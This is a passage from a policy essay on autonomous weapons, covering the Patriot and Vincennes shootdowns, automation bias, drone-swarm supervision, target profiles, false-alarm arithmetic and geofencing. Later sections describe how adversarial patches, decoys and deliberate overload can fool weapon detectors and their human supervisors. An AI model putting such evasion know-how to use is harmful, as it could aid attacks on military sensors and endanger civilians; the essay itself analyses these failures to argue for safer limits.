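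The crews' screens and training made it hard for them to doubt the computers' conclusions. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays those conclusions as icons, and the icon for a ballistic missile looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software", which makes sense during heavy missile attacks but not when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

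Hawley traces the problem further back, to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot's designers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, but Patriot works lower down, where much more can confuse it. The mode also gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Early studies advised against using it on aircraft, and the Army at first agreed. After Patriot used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army became very confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then cut the crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

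The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but Hawley is less hopeful about this. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and that reliable supervision of a complex one is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". The Army made some improvements after 2003, and instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, according to Hawley, training was not substantially longer, soldiers still left these jobs before becoming truly proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted.

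### The Vincennes in 1988

A crew can also make the wrong decision when its equipment provides accurate data. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire, so the engagement was not autonomous. It is relevant because the case for supervision depends on the assumption that people with accurate data and the power to hold fire will use them well.

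The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft and ships at once. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain learned of the aircraft only about four minutes before that decision and effectively had less than a minute to make it.

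Some of what the captain heard in those minutes was wrong. A sailor had picked up a military IFF code and identified the aircraft as an Iranian F-14 fighter. His equipment was still set to pick up signals from the distance of the airfield, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. Another sailor then reported several times that the aircraft was descending toward the ship and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb at a glance. He told investigators he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

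Medical experts who assisted the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure an attack is under way may reject data that don't fit and misperceive the rest. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, including recent F-14 flights from the same airfield and intelligence warnings about that holiday weekend.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Both held that the captain acted reasonably given what he knew. The captain had already shown the kind of restraint people hope for from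 a human supervisor, holding fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm a fighter. A few minutes later, he decided to fire.

The mistake also persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first told the public the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found it was climbing and inside the corridor.

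Bode and Watts point out that a nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data and did not fire, because its captain thought the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. This suggests the data were good enough for the right decision. But the Sides does not seem to have been in a gunfight, so its captain had an easier job.

The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct information from theirs, so telling crews to trust their machines either more or less would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the services that ran these systems, describing the Army as biased toward the system and the Navy as biased toward the human. They conclude that training, doctrine and certification can reduce such errors, but that accidents remain possible, especially when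 people are under stress.

### Automation bias and vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. A veto blurs this distinction, because going along with a weapon in automatic mode requires no action. A supervisor who has checked the target and agrees behaves the same as one who is not paying attention, so the lack of an objection is poor evidence that anyone judged the target.

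*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment with a military theme. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid. The experiment varied whether the aid was a human or an AI and how much testing and training it had supposedly had. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

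As predicted, people's reliance on AI advice followed a curve as their background in AI increased. Those with the least background were slightly averse to the advice, and those with a little background relied on it too much. This bias levelled off among those with the most background. People's responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be.

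If this carries over to weapons, the most worrying supervisor is someone who has had a short course and feels comfortable with the system. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, and the curve does not show that more training would move anyone along it. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from other people. That is plausible for someone taking advice about a picture, but less so for a crew that has drilled the same response for months and thinks a missile is coming.

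Horowitz (2026) suggests, in an article on AI and nuclear stability, that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Patriot's history gives some reason to doubt this. Hawley has found that long periods of successful operation make people complacent, and the Army trusted Patriot most after its apparent success in 1991. The kind of experience probably matters. Operators learn when to question a system by often seeing it fail. The crew of a reliable weapon mostly sees it work, and so learns that checking is a waste of time, unless trainers deliberately show them failures.

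Supervisors also have to stay alert, which Hawley says people find very difficult to do for long when nothing unusual happens. The general who asked for a study of the 2003 shootdowns described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that people are slower to notice a problem and take over when they have not been controlling the system themselves. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a human is most needed.

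Cars provide the most evidence from everyday use, since far more people supervise a car's automation than a missile battery. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part, and judged that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers engaged enough. The crashes show that some people stop supervising even when their own lives depend on it, but without a rate per mile they don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts, and four months later the regulator opened an investigation that covered the new software too.

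Soldiers are under discipline and work in shifts, so they may do better than drivers. But a driver can look out of the windscreen, and a Patriot crew has no similar way to check what an icon stands for.

### What decades of service show

Supporters of supervised weapons can reply that these are a few disasters in a very long record. Bode and Watts report that at least 89 militaries use air defence systems of this general kind. Ships have carried automatic guns and missiles for decades and have rarely shot down airliners. Even Hawley, who is pessimistic about supervision, supports a high level of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles. He warns that such an attack can overwhelm operators who trust the system too little and don't give it enough freedom.

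The good record is a strong argument for the weapons but a weaker one for the supervisor. *Warfare* notes that a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine" with Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome. If the supervisor can do so little in the time available, the record must come mostly from something else, most likely the surroundings. A missile flying fast and low over the water toward a warship looks like almost nothing else, and there is often nothing nearby that the weapon could hit by mistake. Even in these surroundings, Phalanx guns have had accidents.

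The record therefore supports supervised weapons best under particular conditions:

- There are few civilians or friendly forces in the area, so a wrong classification seldom has a victim.
- The targets are machines whose speed and path differ clearly from those of anything harmless.
- The crew is experienced, knows how the system tends to fail, and has information from outside the system.

A warship on the open sea with a good crew meets all three conditions. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were surrounded by friendly aircraft, and their crews were poorly prepared for that. The Vincennes was close to a busy airport, so its long-range radar gave the crew much less extra time than usual. The American directive's exemption for supervised defence suits a ship at sea much better than a base beside an airport, but as written it applies regardless of how much civilian traffic is nearby.

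Years of service can also mislead. A defence that has been switched on for 10,000 hours with nothing ambiguous in range has shown only that it doesn't fire in those conditions. The Army learned more about Patriot's supervision from a month in Iraq's very crowded airspace than from years of peacetime operation.

Bode and Watts are much more critical. They argue that air defence has gradually reduced operators to a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex", and that governments now treat this as normal without having debated it. An operator does little from moment to moment, but must recognise when a very complicated system is wrong and act within seconds. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, its weaknesses and the situation around it, and that they can question its choices as well as abort an attack.

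Their account of how supervision fails is convincing and agrees closely with what Hawley saw from inside the Army. It does not show how often supervision fails, since they chose their cases because something had gone wrong. The role of automation is also unclear in two of the four cases. Investigators established that a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, but not how automatically the crew was operating the system. The launcher was working without its usual command vehicle and separate radar, so the crew probably knew very little about what they were shooting at, which would have been dangerous at any level of automation.

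The other case is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian Tor-M1 system shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode. According to Iranian officials, the operator had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles over a period of hours and mistook the airliner for one. He tried to get authorisation from his superiors but could not reach them, and with about ten seconds to decide, he fired. Armies often require a second person's approval as a safeguard, but getting it by radio takes time, and the call can fail. They therefore need to settle in advance whether an operator who gets no answer should hold fire or use his own judgment.

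### One supervisor and many weapons

Supervision is harder when one person watches several weapons, as armies want with drones. Suppose each drone proposes an attack once every ten minutes on average, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. A supervisor with ten drones is busy only half the time, but if the proposals come at random, another one arrives during more than a third of the checks and has to wait. With twenty drones, the checks take up all of the supervisor's time, and the backlog grows.

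Real proposals would come in clusters, because drones that search the same area tend to find the same column of vehicles at the same moment. If ten drones propose attacks together, and each waits 60 seconds for a veto before it strikes, the supervisor can check only two of them. The other eight attack unchecked, although all ten are formally under human supervision. If the drones must wait for approval instead, eight of the targets may escape. Adding supervisors would help, but it would give up much of the saving that made the drones attractive.

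Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) accept in *Meaningful Human Command* that close control doesn't fit forces with many robots per person, and think armies should stop aiming for it. In their view, the popular idea of "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a human who micromanages them. They prefer to adapt mission command, in which a commander states an operation's purpose, constraints and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Officers have long commanded large units this way, without approving each shot.

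Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the analogy. Mission command relies on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and they answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant ordered to destroy the vehicles on a road will usually understand without being told that the commander didn't mean the ambulance, but a drone will spare the ambulance only if its software can distinguish it from the other vehicles. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional scenario, not an experiment, so it is still unclear how well machines can follow a commander's intent. Until they can, command over a swarm mostly means choosing its settings before launch. That may be reasonable for some missions, but a commander who does it should not also count on a supervisor to catch the mistakes.

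### When the enemy overloads the crew

An enemy can deliberately use up the time a supervisor has to check targets. Every additional missile, drone or decoy on the screen needs some of the supervisor's attention, and a decoy can cost much less than a missile. The crew can check each object more hastily, let some through, or switch to automatic mode and stop checking individual objects. Switching may be the right decision in a saturation attack, but it gives the enemy considerable influence over when human checks stop, and the enemy may choose a moment when friendly aircraft are overhead. An enemy who jams the link to a distant weapon cuts off the supervisor entirely, and the weapon then does whatever its designers chose for it to do when the link is lost.

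The overload can come from somewhere else. While Flight 655 approached, the Vincennes was fighting at least two groups of gunboats, one of its two guns had jammed, and at one point it turned so hard at 30 knots that it heeled sharply. The captain thought the boats were the most immediate danger and kept his own display on them, so he depended on what others told him about the aircraft. The fight was about as effective a distraction as a deliberate one could have been, though nobody has shown that Iran planned it that way.

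If a crew always holds fire near civilian air traffic, an attacker can exploit that caution by flying there. Crowe argued in 1988 that the airliner's position in an air corridor proved little, since an attacker might use a corridor for cover and corridors took up more than half of the Persian Gulf. Crews don't stop the weapon whenever they are in doubt, because a supervisor who stops it too often can lose the ship.

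Overloaded supervisors can quickly halt everything with a command to hold fire, which takes one decision however many targets are on the screen. But this leaves the defended troops exposed to any real missiles among the false ones. The US Air Force did something similar after the loss of the F-18 in 2003, when it barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of action. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

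## Restricting the weapon to a narrow class of targets

A supervisor who can't check every target has to rely on the weapon to tell targets from everything else. Commanders think in categories, such as air-defence radars or tanks, but a weapon responds only to what its sensors measure. Before launch, somebody has to translate the category into a target profile, and any mistake in the translation recurs on every mission.

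### From a category to a sensor pattern

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British group that scrutinises weapons, uses landmines as an example. Armies lay anti-personnel mines to hit enemy soldiers, but a typical mine might explode under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, including a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, so most people on foot would not set it off, but a bus would do so as readily as a tank. A better spring would not solve this, because the mine measures only pressure.

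Weapons with better sensors can require a target to meet several conditions. A ship's gun might fire only at an object that returns a radar echo, closes at more than 200 metres per second and is on course to pass near the ship. Each condition excludes some harmless objects but may also exclude some real targets, such as a missile that weaves. Article 36 points out that very narrow target profiles tend to miss targets, while crude ones hit things nobody meant to attack. How narrow the profile should be depends on what else is in the area.

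Developers train an image classifier on many labelled pictures instead of writing the conditions down. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until pictures of tanks get high scores and other pictures get low ones. The profile is then every image that scores above some threshold, and a false alarm may not look like a tank to a person.

Four kinds of weapon illustrate the range. The first is Harpy, a radar-hunting munition. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", and IAI advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. While circling, Harpy compares each radar emission it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives if it finds a match. If the radar goes silent before impact, the munition breaks off the attack, so a radar crew can save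 itself by switching the radar off. That may suit the attacker almost as well, because a silent radar can't guide missiles.

Aurel Sari notes that Harpy confirms a target by its radar transmissions, the same feature that defines the target category. An object that transmits like a hostile air-defence radar is very probably an air-defence radar. Phalanx, the automatic gun on warships, is similar. An incoming missile is dangerous mostly because of its speed and path, and the gun's radar measures both.

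Sensor-fuzed shells use a cruder profile. Artillery fires the shell at a place where someone expects armoured vehicles, and the shell releases a small number of submunitions, usually two. Each scans the ground as it falls and fires at an object whose heat and shape match the profile. It searches only a few hectares for a few seconds, so a crude profile does less damage than it would in a drone that searched for hours.

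Image-based seekers identify targets by their appearance. SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, compares what its camera detects with the learned appearance of a type of target. In standard use, the operator assigns a particular target to each bomb. According to Sari, Rafael lets users set the policy on whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack another. If such a weapon searched by itself for, say, rocket launchers, its reliability would depend on how well the visual features typical of launchers distinguish them from lorries.

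| Weapon | Intended targets | What triggers it | What else may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Hostile air-defence radars | An emission that matches a stored library | The same model of radar in friendly hands |
| Phalanx | Incoming missiles and hostile aircraft | A radar echo with a threatening speed and path | Friendly aircraft, clouds of radar-reflecting material |
| Sensor-fuzed shell | Armoured vehicles | Heat and shape | Other large vehicles with warm engines |
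| Image-based seeker | Whatever types its developers trained it on | A high score from a classifier | Nobody can list it completely |

An ordinary shell explodes at the chosen spot whatever is there. A sensor-fuzed shell fired at the same spot also checks that something like a vehicle is present, so its target profile further restricts a choice a person has already made. This is a good argument for putting sensors in weapons, but it is much weaker for a munition that searches hundreds of square kilometres, because the profile then largely determines what is attacked.

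Manufacturers have also been widening the classes. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller relative of Harpy that adds a camera and an infrared sensor, and advertises automatic attacks on "both stationary and moving targets of all types". A radar crew can no longer escape it just by switching off the radar. But Harpy's long record against radars is poor evidence of how well the new weapon will choose targets by appearance. Phalanx's target class has widened too. The U.S. Navy lists small fast boats, helicopters and drones among the current version's targets, and many civilians use such craft.

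### When the profile fits and the attack is still wrong

Suppose a munition finds the radar its commander wanted to destroy, and it matches the target library perfectly, but it is parked 30 metres from a hospital ward. The attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The munition cannot assess that harm from the radar's signal, which contains no information about patients.

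The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that commanders have to make this judgment before activation, for every strike that might occur in the area while the weapon is active. That is feasible for a few radars on a remote ridge, but close to impossible if the radars are on trucks that may park anywhere in a city. An enemy who deliberately parks one beside a hospital breaks the law, but the attacker still has to take the patients into account.

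People can also lose their status as targets within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor data as one who is about to shoulder a weapon. Governments also disagree about what some signals mean. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, whereas the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would deal with the problem for soldiers on foot, but not for a tank crew that wants to surrender, because a tank with a white cloth hanging from its hatch still looks like a tank to the weapon's sensors.

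One possible remedy is a second profile for things the weapon must spare, such as ambulances. Article 36 has doubts about this. The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, while a list of protected shapes in effect requires civilians to identify themselves to the weapon. If soldiers learn that a red cross stops certain munitions, some will paint red crosses on their trucks, and the emblem will protect real ambulances less. These are good reasons not to rely on such a list, but an extra check that can only prevent attacks is hard to object to, provided that nobody loosens the main profile because of it.

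### The Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has one of the simplest profiles of any autonomous weapon, but two accidents show how it can still go wrong.

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate Jarrett was escorting the battleship Missouri off Kuwait. Iraq had already fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the ships that day, and the Jarrett's Phalanx had not fired because the missile was out of range. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, describes what happened that afternoon. The crew of the British destroyer Exeter saw smoke on shore, from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned that another missile was probably coming. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that confuse a missile's guidance, which came down between the two ships. The Jarrett's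 Phalanx, which was set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its 20-millimetre rounds hit the Missouri.

The error was in the target profile, because a harmless cloud of chaff met its conditions for a threat. No one was in the cloud, so if it had been on the Jarrett's other side, the gun would only have wasted ammunition. But bullets that miss or pass through a target keep going, and a target profile doesn't cover what is behind the target. The chaff was another ship's defence, released because people had raised a false alarm. It was meant to deceive an enemy's sensor, but it confused the Jarrett's defences instead.

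The 1996 accident is less clear. On June 4, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a radar-reflecting target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The destroyer's Phalanx hit the plane instead, and both airmen ejected and survived. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official suspected a mechanical problem. Four months later, a Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer for giving the order to fire before confirming the plane's position and the captain for failing to notice the mistake, according to the same newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

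So the official cause was human error, but the error could bring down a plane only because the profile did not distinguish the plane from its target. According to an older Navy fact sheet on GulfLINK, a US government website about the Gulf War, Phalanx was designed to engage fixed-wing aircraft as well as missiles. The Intruder therefore belonged to the target class, the gun worked as intended, and only the timing of an officer's order could have protected the plane.

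The difficulty of that timing depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two governments disagreed about. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said the cable was 100 metres long. At the plane's speed of 340 knots, the target would have followed about 23 seconds behind it by the American figure and little more than half a second behind by the Japanese one. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that help crews see what the gun is pointing at, which addresses the problem on the Yugiri if someone has time to look at the picture.

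### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the objects it flags if targets are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the targets it examines and 1% of other objects. It searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 10 are enemy rocket launchers and the rest are lorries, buses and farm machinery. On average, it flags 9.5 launchers and 9.9 other objects. If the weapon attacks everything the detector flags, only about 49% of the objects it attacks are launchers.

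If the area contains only one launcher, the detector flags it 95% of the time, along with about 10 other objects. Now about 9% of the engagements are right, and the other 91% hit something else. In general,

*share of engagements that are right = (d × T) / (d × T + f × N)*

where *T* is the number of targets, *N* the number of other objects, *d* the share of targets the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags.

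The detector is the same in both cases. On a test range with 500 launchers and 500 lorries, it would be right 99% of the time. A manufacturer could honestly report that figure, but a commander could learn almost nothing from it about a mission in which launchers are rare. The share also falls as an attack succeeds. Once a group of munitions has destroyed nine of the ten launchers, those still searching face the second case.

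Developers can set a stricter threshold. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.1% of other objects but reduces the share of targets detected to 80%. About 89% of engagements would be correct if there were ten launchers, and about 44% if there were only one. For 95% of engagements to be correct with one launcher, a detector that finds 95% of targets could wrongly flag at most one in 20,000 other objects.

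The risk of a mistaken attack also depends on how often the weapon checks each object. A drone that circles for an hour may check the same bus 50 times. If each check carried an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, the bus would have about a 40% chance of triggering an attack. Real errors are not independent, because a bus that resembles a launcher from one angle will probably still resemble it a second later. Designers can require several matches in a row, which removes most random errors but not those caused by a lasting resemblance.

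The same arithmetic gives a much better result for Harpy. A thousand lorries hardly affect that result, since lorries don't transmit like air-defence radars. It depends on how many objects could plausibly match the target profile, and for some profiles that number is close to zero. For a weapon that recognises vehicles by their appearance, nearly every vehicle on the road could match. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on any warm engine. If it has one shot, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are nearby, so more traffic reduces the attack's military value as well as its safety.

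### Battlefields that differ from the training pictures

Figures such as 95% and 1% come from tests, and they are reliable only if the battlefield resembles the test. In 2021 the news site Defense One reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Developers had trained the program on images of a single missile from a slanting angle, then tried it on images of several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

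The gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy itself, because designers may want to use confidence as a limit. A rule such as "attack only if confidence is above 90%" protects people if wrong answers come with low scores. But a classifier's confidence scores are also a product of training, so they may match how often it is right on images like those in the training set and be badly wrong on others. The Air Force program was an early experiment, and newer classifiers are much better, but they can still encounter an angle, a season or a kind of vehicle missing from their training data.

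Vehicles change appearance quickly in war. In Ukraine, tank crews have welded cages and nets over their vehicles to stop drones, and some tanks now look like moving sheds. A classifier trained on pictures from before the war may miss them. If developers then add caged tanks to the training set, the classifier may learn to associate cages with tanks, making it more likely to misidentify an ambulance fitted with a protective cage as a target.

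A stored library of radar signals also goes out of date, but the resulting errors are usually safer than a trained classifier's. If an enemy fields a new radar whose signal isn't in the library, Harpy doesn't attack it. A trained classifier scores every image, including images of things unlike anything in its training data, and some of those scores will be high.

Testing therefore has to include things the weapon should not attack. Article 36 argues that it would be wrong to test an engine-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it in that place is carrying out an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits. This standard is hard to meet with image-based seekers, because even their developers may not know what else could trigger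 them.

### Decoys, camouflage and printed patches

An enemy will also try to make the battlefield differ from the training pictures. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people by having marines walk around in front of it. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree.

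A human guard would have noticed marines giggling inside a cardboard box. The detector had probably learned what walking people look like, and none of the marines looked like that. The test involved only one robot and eight people, and more varied training would presumably have let the detector catch these particular tricks. But the marines didn't need to know anything about the software, which suggests that evasion can be easy.

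An adversarial patch is a more technical kind of camouflage. It is a pattern that a computer has optimised so that a detector fails to recognise whatever carries it. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a person could escape a common detector by holding up a printed patch. In 2020 den Hollander and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO digitally placed patches on aerial images of large military assets such as aircraft. A patch that covered only a small part of an aircraft could hide the whole aircraft from a detector.

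Digital tests leave out shadows, weather and blur from distance. Du and colleagues (2022) therefore printed patches, put them on or around real cars and photographed the cars from above. The patches still made the detector considerably worse at detecting the cars, though outdoor conditions affected how well they worked.

These experiments show that patches can work outdoors, but they are weak evidence of how well patches would work against weapons in service. The researchers could optimise their patches against a detector they had, whereas an enemy might have to capture one or guess. Detectors have also improved since then. The camera on a diving munition records its target from changing distances and angles, and a munition that also has radar or infrared is harder to fool with a printed pattern. Armies have good reason to keep secret how their seekers perform against patches. Mathematicians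 can prove that some classifiers withstand certain small changes to an image, but such proofs can't cover every way an enemy might disguise a tank, because nobody can list them all.

Old-fashioned decoys have a better record in war. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, which had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in saying so. If they were right, Russia used missiles that each cost far more than a decoy. The decoys deceived the Russian crews who found them with drones, so keeping a human in the process does not guarantee protection against deception.

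A weapon that mistakes a wooden decoy in an empty field for a missile launcher wastes a missile, but one that mistakes a bus for a launcher kills the passengers. A single accuracy figure can hide how harmful a detector's mistakes are. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, 10 of which are launchers, suppose one detector misses five launchers and flags nothing else, while another finds all ten but also flags five buses. Each makes five mistakes and is 99.5% accurate, but only the second will kill civilians. Anyone who buys or approves a weapon should ask for separate figures for missed targets and false detections.

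Most published work on patches is about hiding targets, which mainly wastes weapons. Deception can still lead to deaths indirectly. A weapon may strike a decoy that stands near houses. An army that keeps missing disguised launchers may lower its threshold for identifying one, and its weapons would then mistake more lorries for launchers. An enemy could also make something harmless match the target profile, to provoke the kind of accident that Senator Gallego fears would turn allies away.

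### How much a narrow military class helps

The ICRC points out that its proposal to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, is close to what militaries do now. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians.

There are two main reasons for such a restriction. The first is that the commander's judgment stays valid for longer. A warship will almost certainly still be a lawful target an hour after the weapon is launched, while a hotel where troops are staying may not be. The second is that military objects tend to be easier to recognise. A profile based on a submarine's sound and shape is unlikely to fit a merchant ship. Lundgren and Wood note that weapons against equipment can often rely on very distinct markers, and that machines are generally better at identifying platforms than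 at judging whether a person is a combatant.

Trucks are the hardest test of the proposal. Soldiers often use ordinary utility trucks, and civilians flee in similar ones. The same truck can be a lawful target while it carries troops to the front and a civilian object after it has dropped them off. The difference is in how people use the truck, so a better camera would not solve the problem. A narrow class of targets avoids it by excluding trucks.

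This restriction would make the weapon less useful militarily. Armies move much of their ammunition and many of their soldiers in trucks, and in Ukraine both sides have used civilian vans and cars near the front. An enemy who knows that autonomous weapons ignore vans has a reason to use more vans, which puts civilian drivers at greater risk from every other weapon. But the restriction would apply only when the weapon picks the target, so a drone pilot could still attack individual trucks after seeing soldiers climb in. The disadvantage is greatest under heavy jamming, when pilots can't control their drones and armies most want autonomy. The restriction seems justified on roads that civilians use, and harder to justify on a stretch of front that they left two years ago.

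An object can be military by nature and still belong to the weapon's own side. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks and S-300 air-defence systems, and each has captured vehicles from the other. A munition that attacks every S-300 radar could therefore attack its own side's. A tank profile has the same problem unless the weapon can read markings, which mud can cover, or receive a coded reply. Commanders can guard against this by sending such weapons only to areas where they have no forces of their own, but they must set that limit separately from the target profile.

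A tank can also stop being a military objective. In 2022 Ukraine displayed wrecked Russian tanks in a square in central Kyiv, where families came to look at them. Destroying one again would bring no military advantage, so it would not be a lawful target. As Sari argues, the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object the weapon is about to hit, so knowing that its class is military isn't enough. An image-based seeker might give a wreck a high score, especially if it still has its turret and gun.

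Harpy would not attack the wrecks in Kyiv, because they don't transmit. An air-defence radar's emission shows both what kind of object it is and that it is operating, and few other target profiles show both. An incoming missile's motion provides similar information. A parked tank's shape doesn't show whether the tank still works.

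## Restricting the weapon in place, time and number

A commander who can't list everything that might match a target profile can still send the weapon to a place that contains little besides the intended targets, for a short time and with few shots. None of these limits requires the weapon to recognise a target. But the weapon must work out its own position to stay within a set area, and an enemy can interfere with that.

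### How a geofence works

A geofence consists of a stored boundary, an estimate of the weapon's position, enough margin to stop or turn, and an action to take at the edge. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes keep-in fences, which confine a drone to an area, from keep-out fences, which surround places such as airports. A weapon might have one keep-in fence around a battlefield and several keep-out fences around the villages inside it.

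Before launch, planners load the boundary as a polygon, a list of corner points. In flight, software repeatedly tests whether the weapon's computed position is inside it. One common method is to extend a line outward from that position and count how often it crosses the boundary. If the count is odd, the position is inside.

Checking whether a vehicle is inside a boundary is the easy part, and engineers have proved software for this correct. It is harder to decide how far before the boundary the system must act. In *SAFEGUARD Progress and Test Results for A Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a NASA device for small drones that uses three nested boundaries. The outermost is the real limit. Inside it, a "terminate" boundary triggers an emergency action such as cutting the motors. The distance between the two is the farthest the drone could travel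 after losing power. A warning boundary further inside gives the autopilot a chance to turn away first.

The margins have to grow with speed. A drone takes about 2.5 seconds to fall from 30 metres. Ignoring wind and air resistance, it would land 5 metres ahead if it was flying at 2 metres per second, and 15 metres ahead at 6 metres per second. Wind can carry it further, so Young and colleagues were exploring margins that assume worse winds than the forecast. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) gives a margin of 2,572 metres for an aircraft flying at 128.6 metres per second, to leave 20 seconds for a decision.

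In one of NASA's tests, a drone's flight plan led into a forbidden zone above a road junction, and the drone turned back at the warning boundary three times. The testers then simulated a broken autopilot that ignored the warning, and the device made the drone land before it reached the zone.

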